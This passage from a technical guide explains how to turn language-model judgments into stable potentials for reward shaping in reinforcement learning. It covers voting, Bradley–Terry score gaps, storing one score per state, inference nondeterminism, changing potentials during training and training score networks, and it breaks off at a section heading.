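This method works less well if the model reasons before it answers, because the model then tends to put most of the probability on one score. In Wang and colleagues' tests, reasoning cut the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The distribution then reflects only one line of reasoning, so the designer would have to sample several and average their scores. Leaving out the reasoning usually improved expected scores, but it can make small models much less accurate at comparisons. Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on one set fell from 75.4 to 33.4 percent.

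A small standard error does not mean that a score is right. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 written answers three times each. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3 percent of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3 percent. However, their scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.28 and 0.34, while the human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.97 on average. Llama also scored answers an average of 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. Adding the same amount to every state's score would not change their order, but such weak correlations imply that the order is often wrong.

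Using several models can reduce errors that remain when one model is asked repeatedly. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the standard deviation was about 0.05 for repeated scores from one model and 0.10 to 0.22 for scores from three different models. Each model should score every state, because some models are more generous than others. On one measure, Mistral-Large-3 gave an average of 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini 0.823. If the stricter model scored B and the more generous one scored C, part of the apparent progress from B to C would come from the change of model.

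### When an answer contains no usable score

If an answer contains no valid score, the program can ask again up to a fixed number of times. If every retry fails, it should leave the answer out and average the rest rather than record a 0, which would mean "no progress". If the last of B's five answers had failed, the other four would still average 0.4, but counting the failure as 0 would lower the mean to 0.32.

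If every answer for a state fails, the program can give it the potential of the state the agent first reached it from. If B took A's potential of 0.1, picking up the key would earn 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.01, and opening the door would earn 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.53. The agent would get the same discounted total by the time it reached C, but almost all of the encouragement would come one step late.

When the model compares two states, Müller and Kudenko leave "no difference" answers out of training, but this can make the model look more certain than it is. If the model prefers state B to state A twice and sees no difference three times, leaving out the ties makes the vote unanimous for B. Counting each tie as half a vote for each state gives B 3.5 of the five votes, or 70 percent.

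### Turning votes into score gaps

The vote share of one state over another is the fraction of repeated comparisons in which the model ranks the first state higher. If the model ranks B above A in four of five comparisons, B's vote share over A is 0.8.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each state s a score u(s) and assumes that the chance of preferring state a to state b depends only on the difference between their scores:

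P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b))).

Setting this probability equal to the vote share p and solving for the difference gives

u(a) − u(b) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

A unanimous vote implies an infinite gap, which a program can't use. One remedy is to add pseudo-counts, which are imaginary votes, to each side. The last column of the table is computed with one imaginary vote added to each side.

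| Votes for B and A | B's vote share | Score gap | Gap with pseudo-counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| 5 and 0 | 1 | infinite | 1.79 |
| 10 and 0 | 1 | infinite | 2.40 |

Pseudo-counts also make the gap depend on the number of votes, so ten unanimous votes produce a larger gap than five. Another remedy is regularisation, which penalises large scores when fitting the model. Small samples warrant some caution because a language model with no preference would still split five votes 4–1 or 5–0, in either direction, 37.5 percent of the time.

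The gap measures how consistently the model ranks one state above another, not how much closer that state is to the goal. If the model always ranks B above A and C above B, the two gaps are equal, even if opening the door takes ten times as many steps as fetching the key.

Token probabilities can also replace repeated votes. For a yes-or-no question, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "yes" and divides the sum by the total for "yes" and "no". A result of 0.8 gives the same gap of 1.39 as four votes out of five, without the sampling noise.

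### The theorem on inconsistent rankings

Lin and colleagues proved that as a model's rankings of two states become more inconsistent, the scores fitted to those rankings converge. The standard fitting method minimises a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For one pair with vote share p, let q be the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the same preference. The loss is

−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)].

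Fitting scores to all the individual answers is equivalent to fitting them to the vote shares. As the vote share p approaches ½, the loss approaches −½ ln(q(1 − q)), where q is the probability given by the two states' scores. This loss is lowest, at ln 2 ≈ 0.69, when q(1 − q) reaches its maximum of ¼. That happens at q = ½, which means the two scores are equal.

Lin and colleagues reward the agent with the undiscounted difference between consecutive scores, so an evenly split vote gives a reward of zero. With discounting, equal potentials produce a small penalty, but it is the same in either direction and so favours neither state.

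However, the proof treats the rest of the loss as fixed, and most states appear in more than one pair. If the designer compares only A with B and B with C, the two gaps can be fitted independently and the theorem holds exactly. Comparing A with C as well links the three gaps, because the gap from A to C must equal the sum of the other two. Suppose each pair gets ten votes. A and B split theirs evenly, C beats A nine times, and C beats B six times. The best fit without pseudo-counts puts B 0.44 above A and C 0.89 above B. A and B get different scores despite their even split because B did better than A against C, which suggests that B is further along.

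Combining evidence from several pairs in this way can correct some mistakes. In Lin and colleagues' grid world with one locked door, the language model Mixtral ranked consecutive states correctly 65 percent of the time. Scores trained on single answers from Mixtral ranked them correctly 74 percent of the time. With Llama-3 8B, accuracy rose only from 54 to 55 percent.

The theorem also covers inconsistency but not error. If the model wrongly prefers A to B in all five comparisons, the fitted gap is as large as for a correct unanimous vote, but in the wrong direction. Lin and colleagues use inconsistency as an approximation of error, which works only if the model's answers tend to vary when they are wrong. Order bias, for example, can produce consistent mistakes unless the designer presents each pair in both orders.

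### Experiments with repeated queries

Lin and colleagues first tested repeated queries with artificial labels in a grid world with two locked doors. They added random errors to correct rankings to make datasets that were 60 to 90 percent accurate, simulated one to ten queries per pair, and trained agents with three random seeds in each setting. Agents generally learned better with more queries. Two queries could be enough for fast learning when the labels were accurate. With labels that were only 60 percent accurate, ten queries raised the average return from 0 to almost the optimum.

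Repetition works especially well against random errors because the correct answer has the same advantage on every pair. With ten independent votes at 60 percent accuracy, the majority is right for 63 percent of pairs, tied for 20 percent and wrong for 17 percent. More votes would keep improving these figures. But a real language model may make the same mistake each time it sees a particular pair.

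Lin and colleagues also tested repetition with real answers from Mixtral, the least consistent of their models. With one query per pair, no agent trained on its rankings had succeeded in either grid world with locked doors. Averaged over five seeds, agents trained on score differences learned faster and earned higher returns with five queries per pair than with one in every environment tested. The improvement was largest in the world with one locked door. Mixtral's mistakes must therefore have been inconsistent enough for repetition to help. Lin and colleagues did not test whether using the extra queries on new pairs would have worked as well.

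In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, a follow-up on teams of agents, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) ranked states from each agent's point of view. They again used random errors, this time with three seeds and labels that were 70 or 80 percent accurate. Four queries per pair improved learning in all three tasks. In a task where two agents must each press a switch, one query per pair at 70 percent accuracy failed, but four produced some useful policies. With real answers from a compressed version of Llama-3.1-70B, a second query also helped in two of the tasks but made little difference in the third, where agents already reached the optimal return with one.

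### Why repeated answers make the same mistakes

Mixtral's accuracy of 65 percent shows how much independent votes could help. If each of five votes had a 65 percent chance of being right, the majority would be right with probability

10(0.65)³(0.35)² + 5(0.65)⁴(0.35) + (0.65)⁵ ≈ 0.76.

This calculation assumes that every pair is equally difficult. Suppose instead that the model is right 95 percent of the time on 60 percent of the pairs but only 20 percent of the time on the others. Its average accuracy is still 65 percent. A majority of five is almost always right on the easy pairs but only 6 percent of the time on the hard ones. Voting therefore lowers overall accuracy to 62 percent. Errors are correlated in this example because all five votes are on the same pair, whether easy or hard.

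Experiments with real models show smaller gains than independent votes would give. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) asked three models whether summaries were consistent with their source articles and repeated every question three times. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries. The last column of the table shows roughly what three independent votes would achieve.

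| Model | One answer | Majority of three | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 | 61.4 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8 | 72.3 | 78 |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4 | 80.6 | 89 |

Qwen3-32B was the most accurate and the most consistent of the three, but it gained the least from voting. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a law school admission test. GPT-5 scored 97.4 percent both with one answer and with a majority vote of five, because it repeated its few mistakes every time. Voting raised the scores of small models by 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points on a larger set of questions. Asking the same question repeatedly is therefore likely to help most with weaker models whose answers vary.

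Even then, majority voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) asked two small models 198 graduate-level science questions at least 64 times each. Taking the majority of 64 answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 percent but lowered its accuracy on 56.6 percent of the questions. Even on the questions where Qwen's answers agreed most, the majority answer was right only 52.5 percent of the time. These were multiple-choice questions, not comparisons of states, but the results illustrate the danger of treating a high vote share as proof.

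Using different models makes votes more independent, but less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Their main panel had ten judges, made by giving five small models two prompts each. With a correlation of 0.21, it was worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a correlation of 0.56 and were worth only 1.4. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so no number of additional judges with the same correlation would be worth more than 1.8 independent ones.

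Making judges less correlated doesn't guarantee a better majority vote, because weak judges can outvote strong ones. Adding small models to a panel of three leading models roughly doubled the number of effective votes, but the panel of 11 was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models alone. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) likewise found that the best single model outperformed the whole panel.

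Rewording the question is easier than adding a model, but the evidence for it is mixed. In Yagubyan's tests, a reworded prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, so rewording can reveal verdicts that depend on the wording. But *SynthAVE* (2026) combined 21 pairings of models and prompts and found that a new prompt added little compared with a model from a different family. Hossain and colleagues found no overall difference in how correlated judges were, whether or not they shared a prompt style.

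The designer needs some pairs of states with known answers to find mistakes that every query repeats. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against a small set of trusted examples. For shaping, the designer could take these pairs from a successful demonstration, check by hand which state is closer to the goal, and see how often the model's unanimous votes are wrong.

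## Storing the values so that the potential stays fixed

Storing one value per state guarantees that the shaping terms cancel. If the program instead asks the model again during training, the harm depends mainly on whether the program uses the same answer when the agent enters a state as when the agent leaves it.

### One stored score per state

A stored score can be wrong without affecting the optimal policy. Suppose the program in the running example queries the language model about B only once and stores 0.5, although the average answer is 0.4. Picking up the key now earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35 instead of 0.26, and opening the door earns 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.13 instead of 0.23. The error moves some of the reward one step earlier, but the agent's discounted total on reaching C is 0.467 in both cases.

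The drawback of storing an answer is that any error in it lasts for the whole run, whereas the errors in fresh answers average out over many visits. This is a good reason to combine several answers before storing the result.

### A fresh score for each visit

Suppose instead that the program queries the model each time the agent enters a state and keeps the score until the agent leaves. Let Xₜ be the score for the state the agent reaches at time t. The shaping term for the next move is γXₜ₊₁ − Xₜ. In the discounted sum of these terms, every score between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes as before. If the terminal state has potential zero, the sum is −X₀.

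For example, suppose the agent fetches the key, loses it, fetches it again and goes to the goal. The model scores A at 0.1 and later at 0.0, B at 0.5 and later at 0.3, and C at 0.7. The five shaping terms are 0.35, −0.5, 0.27, 0.33 and −0.7, and their discounted sum is −0.1, the same as with stored scores. The starting score X₀ is random, but the model gives it before the agent has acted, so on average it lowers every policy's return from that starting state by the same amount.

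The individual shaping rewards are still noisy. If each score has standard deviation σ and the errors are independent, the shaping reward for a transition between two nonterminal states has standard deviation σ√(1 + γ²), or about 0.14 when σ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method for agents with unreliable sensors. The agent keeps a probability for each stage of the task, and the potential is the probability-weighted average of the stages' potentials. If the agent in the running example assigned a probability of 65 percent to holding the key and 35 percent to being in A, the potential would be 0.65 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.295. The program uses the same number when the agent arrives in a state and when it leaves that state. The policy and the value estimate also receive the probabilities,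 so they can take the changing potential into account.

### Separate scores for arriving and leaving

The simplest program scores both states at every step and keeps nothing. Hounwanou and colleagues estimated that shaping would need about two model calls per step, which is what such a program would use. Each intermediate state then gets two scores, X′ₜ when the agent arrives and Xₜ when it leaves. The discounted sum of the shaping terms over n steps is

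Σ γᵗ(γX′ₜ₊₁ − Xₜ) = −X₀ + Σ γᵗ(X′ₜ − Xₜ),

where the sum on the left runs from t = 0 to n − 1, the sum on the right runs from t = 1 to n − 1, and the terminal state has potential zero. On the direct route, if the model scores B at 0.5 on arrival and 0.3 on departure, the total is 0.08 instead of −0.1. The difference is 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.18.

If the errors are independent and have mean zero, the remainder is zero on average, so the expected return still ranks the policies correctly. However, each difference X′ₜ − Xₜ has variance 2σ². Over a very long trajectory, the remainder therefore has variance

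2σ²(γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …) = 2σ²γ²/(1 − γ²).

With σ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the variance is 0.985, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 1, about the same as the reward for reaching the goal.

| How the program scores states | Discounted sum of shaping terms | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One stored score per state | −Φ(s₀) | 0 |
| One fresh score per visit | −X₀ | 0.1 |
| Separate scores for arriving and leaving | −X₀ + Σ γᵗ(X′ₜ − Xₜ) | about 1 |

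Shorter tasks accumulate less noise, but it can still obscure the reward for reaching the goal. Over 100 steps, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about 0.9, while a reward of 1 on the last step is discounted to 0.37 at the start. Averaging five answers per call would roughly halve the noise but take five times the compute.

The comparison matters most for algorithms that learn from the returns of whole trajectories. An algorithm that updates its estimates from single steps uses only one shaping term per update, and that term is equally noisy whether or not the program reuses the arrival score.

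### When the two scores differ systematically

Averaging over many episodes removes random noise but not a consistent difference between arrival and departure scores. Suppose a program stores each state's arrival score but asks the model again on departure, and the provider then replaces the model with a version that scores every state 0.05 lower. From then on, the stored arrival scores exceed the new departure scores by 0.05.

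If the gap is d, the remainder is

d(γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹),

which grows with the length of the episode. With γ = 0.99, it approaches 99d for an agent that never finishes. A gap of 0.05 would therefore pay an agent 4.95 for staying in C forever. The direct route to the goal passes through only two intermediate states, so its original return of 0.98 rises by only about 0.10. Even a gap of just over 0.01 is enough to make staying in C the better policy.

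If the departure scores are higher instead, every extra step adds a penalty, and the agent may learn to end the episode quickly, even by failing. Reusing the arrival score on departure prevents both problems, because the two terms then cancel regardless of which version of the model produced the score.

### What to store and how to look it up

A store needs a key that identifies exactly what the program asked. Four parts are enough for most projects:

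| Part of the key | Example | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract state | key held, door locked | Each group of states needs its own value |
| Task | reach the goal | The key may be useless in another task |
| Prompt version | progress prompt 3 | New wording can shift every score |
| Model version | a dated release | A general product name may later refer to a different model |

The description of a state must be identical on every visit, including the order in which it lists the key and the door. A time stamp in the description would create a new entry each time.

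When the agent reaches a state, the program builds the key, looks it up and uses the stored value if there is one. Otherwise, it asks the model, combines the answers and stores the result, which it never overwrites during the run. Many projects run several copies of the environment at once, so two copies may reach a new state together and get different values. The store should accept only the first value and return it to both copies.

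The designer should also fix the prompt and model versions at the start of a run, because changing the model version in the key halfway through would give every state a second value. If the provider withdraws the model during a run, the program can keep the old values and use the replacement only for states that have none. Each state would still have a single value, although the two models might score on different scales.

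### Failed answers and new states

Hounwanou and colleagues warn that shaping is no longer strictly potential-based if more than about 1 percent of answers are malformed or out of range. But the failure rate does not affect policy invariance if the program stores a substitute value for the state, because that value then is the state's potential. Even one failure matters if the program uses the substitute for only a single call. Suppose the program scores state B at 0.4 when the agent arrives, gets no valid answer when the agent leaves, and uses 0 instead. The agent then gains an extra 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

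The substitute value must stay in the store even if a later query would have succeeded. If it is copied from the previous state, the program should copy it only once, because looking it up again on every visit would make the potential depend on the agent's route.

New states need a similar rule. The safest choice is to pause until the model returns a score, or to score all the abstract states before training if there are few enough. If the model is too slow or the query budget has run out, the program can assign a permanent default. Zero is a poor default, because moving from B to an unscored state would then give the agent a shaping reward of −0.4 and discourage it from exploring. Copying B's potential makes that reward only −0.04. Replacing a default later with the model's score changes the potential, which needs more care.

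### Caches that match similar states

Many caches save more calls by reusing an answer for similar states. In *Cache-Efficient Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with LLM-Derived Priors*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tested such a cache on eight text and control tasks. Their language model estimates how likely each action is to be useful, and the agent combines these estimates with its own Q-values. The cache served 78 to 82 percent of requests and reduced the number of model calls by a factor of 3.8 to 4.7.

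Caching did not noticeably reduce the quality of the learned policies. In a test on recorded data from household tasks, agents reached 61 percent of expert performance with uncached suggestions and 62 percent with the cache, compared with 48 percent without suggestions. With a simpler cache whose settings did not adapt during training, they reached 58 percent.

However, this design does not give each state a fixed value. The cache represents states as lists of numbers, finds the nearest stored state and reuses its answer if the two are similar enough. It also discards the least recently used entries, refreshes others and adjusts its similarity threshold during training. Suppose the agent arrives in a doorway and the nearest entry is B, with a potential of 0.4. If another copy of the environment adds entry C before the agent leaves, the nearest entry may become C, with a potential of 0.7.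 The reward for arriving then uses 0.4 and the reward for leaving uses 0.7, so the two values no longer cancel. Shihab and colleagues do not have this problem because they use the cache for suggestions about actions, which do not have to cancel.

A store for potentials should therefore match keys exactly and keep every entry. A million entries of 100 bytes each take up only 100 megabytes. To reuse answers for similar states, a designer can find a new state's nearest neighbour once and save that neighbour's value under the new state's own key.

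### Why temperature zero is not enough

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) points out that language models accessed over the internet give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where a model always chooses the most probable next token.

The cause is that computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, a post on the site msuiche, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can affect the order of the additions. The lab's main explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), is that the load on the server, and therefore the batch size, varies unpredictably.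 The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change the model's choice when two tokens are almost equally probable (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026).

The effect can be large for long answers. According to the msuiche post, the lab's researchers sent the same request to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 times and received 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of one prompt on the much smaller Qwen3-8B, run alone and in four kinds of batch. The answer changed at token 58 in a batch of eight but stayed the same in the three larger batches. A test of one prompt can't show how often batching changes an answer.

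Asking for a single number leaves less room for such changes than asking the model to reason first. But a change in one token can still alter the score when 0.4 and 0.5 are almost equally probable. Suppose the model answers 0.5 instead of 0.4 on 2 percent of calls. If each state is scored once on arrival and again on leaving, and γ = 0.99, the remainder would have a standard deviation of about 0.14 over a long trajectory. In this case, temperature zero would remove most of the noise, but not all of it.

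Reading the score from token probabilities does not solve the problem either. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these probabilities also vary between runs. The variation was negligible near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, the range in which a model's probability is split between neighbouring scores.

Setting a random seed, the number that determines a program's sequence of random choices, does not remove these differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that even runs with fixed seeds can differ at temperature zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that seeds control only the sampling, and that removing the rounding differences requires software that gives the same result in any batch. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that such software produces identical outputs across repeated runs and changing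 batches. But the designer has to control the server to use it, and a new model version or an edited prompt can still change the outputs. It also requires a model call at every visit, whereas a store needs only a lookup.

### Changing the potential on purpose

A designer may want to revise the potential during training, for example after collecting more answers or retraining a score network. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the optimal policy can survive such changes. They define the shaping term as

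γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time at which it arrived in s′. The program has to remember the potential of s from the agent's arrival and subtract that number on departure, even if the potential has changed in the meantime. This is the same rule as using one fresh score per visit, and the terms telescope for the same reason.

The result also requires the shaping term to use the learner's own discount factor, and the learner to choose actions based on the differences between their Q-values, not on the values' absolute size. Always choosing the action with the highest Q-value meets this second condition, and so does choosing it most of the time and acting at random otherwise. In an episodic task, the terminal potential must still be zero.

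Devlin and Kudenko tested the result with potentials that never stop changing. A Q-learning agent had to find its way through a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a square, the program gave that square a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another version, the upper limit was the square's distance from the goal, which tended to reward the agent for moving away from it. Devlin and Kudenko repeated each experiment 100 times. The agent learned the shortest route in both versions but took longer than an agent without shaping, and the completely random potential slowed it more.

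Müller and Kudenko cite this proof to justify improving their potential throughout training. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Length Value Model*. They trained a model to predict how much longer a language model's answer will be, and propose using the prediction as a potential when training the language model. The right prediction would change during training because it depends on how the language model currently writes. They warn that the standard guarantee "no longer applies directly" if the potential and the policy change together, and recommend training the predictor first and then freezing it.

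The two positions are compatible. The original theorem requires a fixed potential, and Devlin and Kudenko's extension allows a changing one if the program stores the value it computed on arriving at each state. But their proof concerns the returns of trajectories, while many learning algorithms also use estimates made under an earlier potential.

For example, suppose the designer lowers C's potential from 0.7 to 0.4. The Q-value for moving from C to the goal was 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and it should now be 0.6. Until the agent updates it, moving from B to C appears to be worth

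0.9 × 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.23,

although its correct value under the new potential is 0.5. Staying in B has an estimated value of 0.41, so the agent may temporarily prefer to stay. The error disappears after the agent has updated its estimates for C and then B, but each further revision can create new errors.

The designer could prevent this by adding the old potential to every Q-value and subtracting the new one. But Wiewiora showed that shaping is equivalent to starting with different Q-values, so a learner with a table of Q-values would then behave as if the revision had never happened. A new potential can influence the agent's exploration only through the temporary mismatch.

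Müller and Kudenko revise their potential up to about 250 times in a run, and acknowledge that frequent changes may hinder learning. They did not compare this with a frozen potential, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues ran no reinforcement learning experiments, so it is unclear how much, if at all, the revisions hinder learning. Freezing the first potential is the simpler choice unless it is clearly poor.

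### Recomputing old rewards

Revisions also cause a problem for learners that reuse past experience. Many algorithms store earlier steps in a replay buffer and repeatedly sample from it. If the buffer contains shaping rewards that were already computed, some of them will come from the old potential.

Take the same change in C's potential from 0.7 to 0.4, with B's potential still at 0.4. An old step from B to C has a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.23. A new step from C back to B has a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.04. If the learner combines the two, a round trip from B to C and back appears to earn

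0.23 + 0.9 × (−0.04) = 0.194.

If either potential is used consistently, the same trip earns −0.076. The difference is 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.27, the part of C's old potential that the new one does not cancel. Repeating the trip forever appears to be worth 1.02, whereas going from B to the goal appears to be worth only 0.23 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.77. The learner would therefore learn to walk back and forth through the door.

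Remembering arrival values does not prevent this, because the terms cancel only within a single episode. Both steps could come from episodes that followed Devlin and Kudenko's rule perfectly, but a learner that samples individual steps can join the beginning of one episode to the end of another.

The size of the error depends on which steps are old. If half the samples of each move came from before the revision, the averages would be 0.095 for B to C and −0.19 for C to B, and the round trip would earn −0.076 again. The mixed rewards would then act like those from a single potential halfway between the old and new ones. In practice the proportions usually differ because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns, and an agent that has stopped opening the door adds no new steps from B to C.

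Müller and Kudenko avoid the problem by recomputing every shaping reward in the buffer each time they retrain the potential. The learner therefore uses a single fixed potential between retrainings, and the original theorem applies to each of these periods separately. They sample answers from one of their models, Qwen3-VL, at a temperature of 0.7, but this randomness doesn't disturb the cancellation because the answers only train the network that supplies the potential, and that network stays the same until the next retraining.

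The rewards are easier to recompute if the buffer stores the task's own reward, the keys of both states and a marker for terminal states, but no shaping reward. The program can then look up the current potentials and calculate γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever it draws a sample. Algorithms that discard their experience after each update have no old rewards to recompute, but a revision in the middle of an episode can still change a state's potential between the agent's arrival and departure. The designer can avoid this by revising the potential only between episodes, once the learner has used and discarded the old data.

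## Training a network to stand in for the language model

Camera images and joint angles almost never repeat exactly, so a program that stored the language model's answers in a table would still have to query the model at nearly every step. The designer can instead train a small neural network, called a score network, on the language model's answers for a sample of states. The score network outputs a number for any state, including states the language model has never judged, and replaces the language model while the agent learns.

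### When a table is not enough

Grouping states keeps a table small, but someone has to write code that recognises each group, which is difficult when the program's only input is an image. There can also be too many text descriptions for the language model to label. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) trained agents for two billion steps on NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels each time it is played. Their 8-billion-parameter language model, running on one graphics processor, could label only about 0.04 percent of what the agents saw.

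Zheng and colleagues had a language model label a game's text messages as helpful or unhelpful for making progress, then tested both a table and a network. The table stored these labels and gave every unlabeled message a 0, while the network learned to predict the label of any message. With all the labels, the table did almost as well as the network, because messages such as "You find a hidden passage" recur often early in the game. With only 1 percent of the labels, the table's results collapsed but the network's hardly changed. They used the outputs as raw bonuses, not as potentials, but the test still shows that a network can make better use of a few labels.

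Some designs don't train a stand-in network. Zhao and colleagues instead have a frozen pretrained model judge where each new situation falls in an ordered list of milestones. This avoids the network's errors but requires a model call for every new situation.

### The training procedure

Training a score network on comparisons takes six steps:

1. Collect states by running a random agent, an exploration algorithm or the agent in training.
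2. Draw pairs of states and ask the language model which state in each pair is closer to the goal.
3. Set some pairs aside for testing. These should come from separate episodes, because neighbouring images in one episode look almost the same.
4. Train the network on the remaining pairs.
5. Stop when the loss on the test pairs no longer falls, and check the network on pairs whose correct order is known.
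6. Freeze the network and use its outputs to compute the potential.

In the fourth step, the network assigns scores u(A) and u(B) to states A and B, and the Bradley–Terry model converts them into q, the probability that B is preferred. If the language model preferred B, the cross-entropy loss is −ln q. Training then raises u(B) and lowers u(A), each in proportion to 1 − q, so the updates shrink as q approaches 1. For example, if both scores start at 0, q is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the first update moves u(B) to 0.5 and u(A) to −0.5, q rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31.

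In a table, this label would change only the values of A and B. A network computes all its scores from the same weights, so the scores of states that look like B rise too. The network can therefore score new states, but it can also spread a mistake to states the language model would have judged correctly.

Because some test labels are wrong, a network's agreement with them can differ from its accuracy. If 65 percent of the labels are right and the errors are random, a network that orders every pair correctly will agree with only 65 percent of the labels. A network that has learned the language model's consistent mistakes may agree with more. The fifth step therefore also needs some pairs whose correct order is known.

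Even with frozen weights, a network may give the same image one potential when the agent arrives at a state and another when it leaves. This can happen if the network uses dropout, which switches off random units during training, or batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others processed with it. The program has to put the network in evaluation mode, which turns both effects off.

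### Training on numeric scores

If the language model gives scores instead of comparisons, the designer can use regression, training the network to minimise the squared error (f(s) − y)², where f(s) is its output for state s and y is the state's score. When one state has several scores, the total error is smallest if the output equals their mean, so the five answers for B in the running example pull the output towards 0.4. The designer can also ask once about each of many similar states and let the network average across them.

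Regression doesn't need pairs of states, and its outputs are already on a scale from 0 to 1. The pairwise loss depends only on differences between scores, so it doesn't determine their overall level. However, a regression network copies any clustering in the language model's scores. If the language model gives 0.5 to every state in the middle of a task, the network learns to do the same.

Zheng and colleagues found that a network trained on helpful-or-unhelpful labels did about as well as one trained on comparisons. They suggest that comparisons might help more later in the game, where messages are more varied. Because a two-way label is coarser than a numeric score, the result doesn't show whether regression on scores works as well as comparisons. A designer who uses such a classifier for shaping should use its probability as the potential. Rounding the probability to 0 or 1, as Zheng and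 colleagues did, would remove most of the differences that shaping relies on.

### Labelling once before training

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) already followed the usual three-stage process of labelling, training a network and then training the agent. It had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model compare pairs of NetHack messages and trained a network on the model's preferences, counting a tie as half a vote for each message. It then set the network's low outputs to zero and divided the rest by a power of the number of times the message had already appeared in the episode. The resulting raw bonus depended on the episode's history, so it could not serve as a potential defined on states alone.

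*Motif* also needed varied observations to label. Klissarov and colleagues trained agents on the game's score for a billion steps and saved 100 episodes every 100 million steps, so the data came from agents of varying skill. A designer whose task gives a reward only on success usually has no such agents.

Lin and colleagues avoid this requirement by sampling pairs of consecutive states at random from the environment. They label between 1,000 and 6,000 pairs, depending on the task, and train the network once. The networks are small, with a single hidden layer of 128 units in two of the three robot tasks. In the grid worlds, they have a few convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, followed by ordinary layers.

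In the grid worlds, Lin and colleagues knew the correct order of any two states, so they could measure the accuracy of both the labels and the network on 1,000 pairs per world. In each table cell, the first number is the percentage of pairs the language model ordered correctly, and the second is the percentage for the network trained on its labels.

| Grid world | Llama-3 8B | Mixtral | Llama-3 70B | GPT-4 |
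|---|---|---|---|---|
| No locked doors | 69 → 77 | 76 → 89 | 93 → 98 | 100 → 100 |
| One locked door | 54 → 55 | 65 → 74 | 89 → 97 | 98 → 98 |
| Two locked doors | 58 → 66 | 60 → 66 | 90 → 96 | 99 → 99 |

The network was more accurate than its labels in all nine cases that did not involve GPT-4, whose labels left little to improve. One likely reason is that the network averages the labels of similar transitions. Many transitions in a grid world are nearly identical, and the network tends to give similar states similar scores. If the language model's errors are random, the correct labels for a kind of transition outnumber the wrong ones, and the network learns the majority label.

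The network also has to give each state a single score, so contradictory labels for the same pair of states cancel out, and other comparisons determine which state scores higher.

Averaging works poorly when labels are close to chance. If a fraction a of the labels is correct and the errors are independent, the number of labels needed for the correct answer to lead by two standard errors is

n = 4a(1 − a) / (a − 0.5)².

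The formula gives about 11 labels at 76 percent accuracy but about 620 at 54 percent. Lin and colleagues had only 3,500 pairs for the whole world with one locked door, which may explain why the network trained on Llama-3 8B's labels gained just one percentage point. At 58 percent accuracy, the formula gives about 150 labels, and the network trained on the same model's labels gained eight points in the world with two locked doors.

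Consistent mistakes could also explain the small gain. If Llama-3 8B misjudged the same transitions every time, more labels would only reinforce the wrong order in the network. The average accuracies don't show which explanation is right, but repeating a sample of the queries could. If the wrong answers change when the same queries are repeated, more labels should help.

### Labelling while the agent learns

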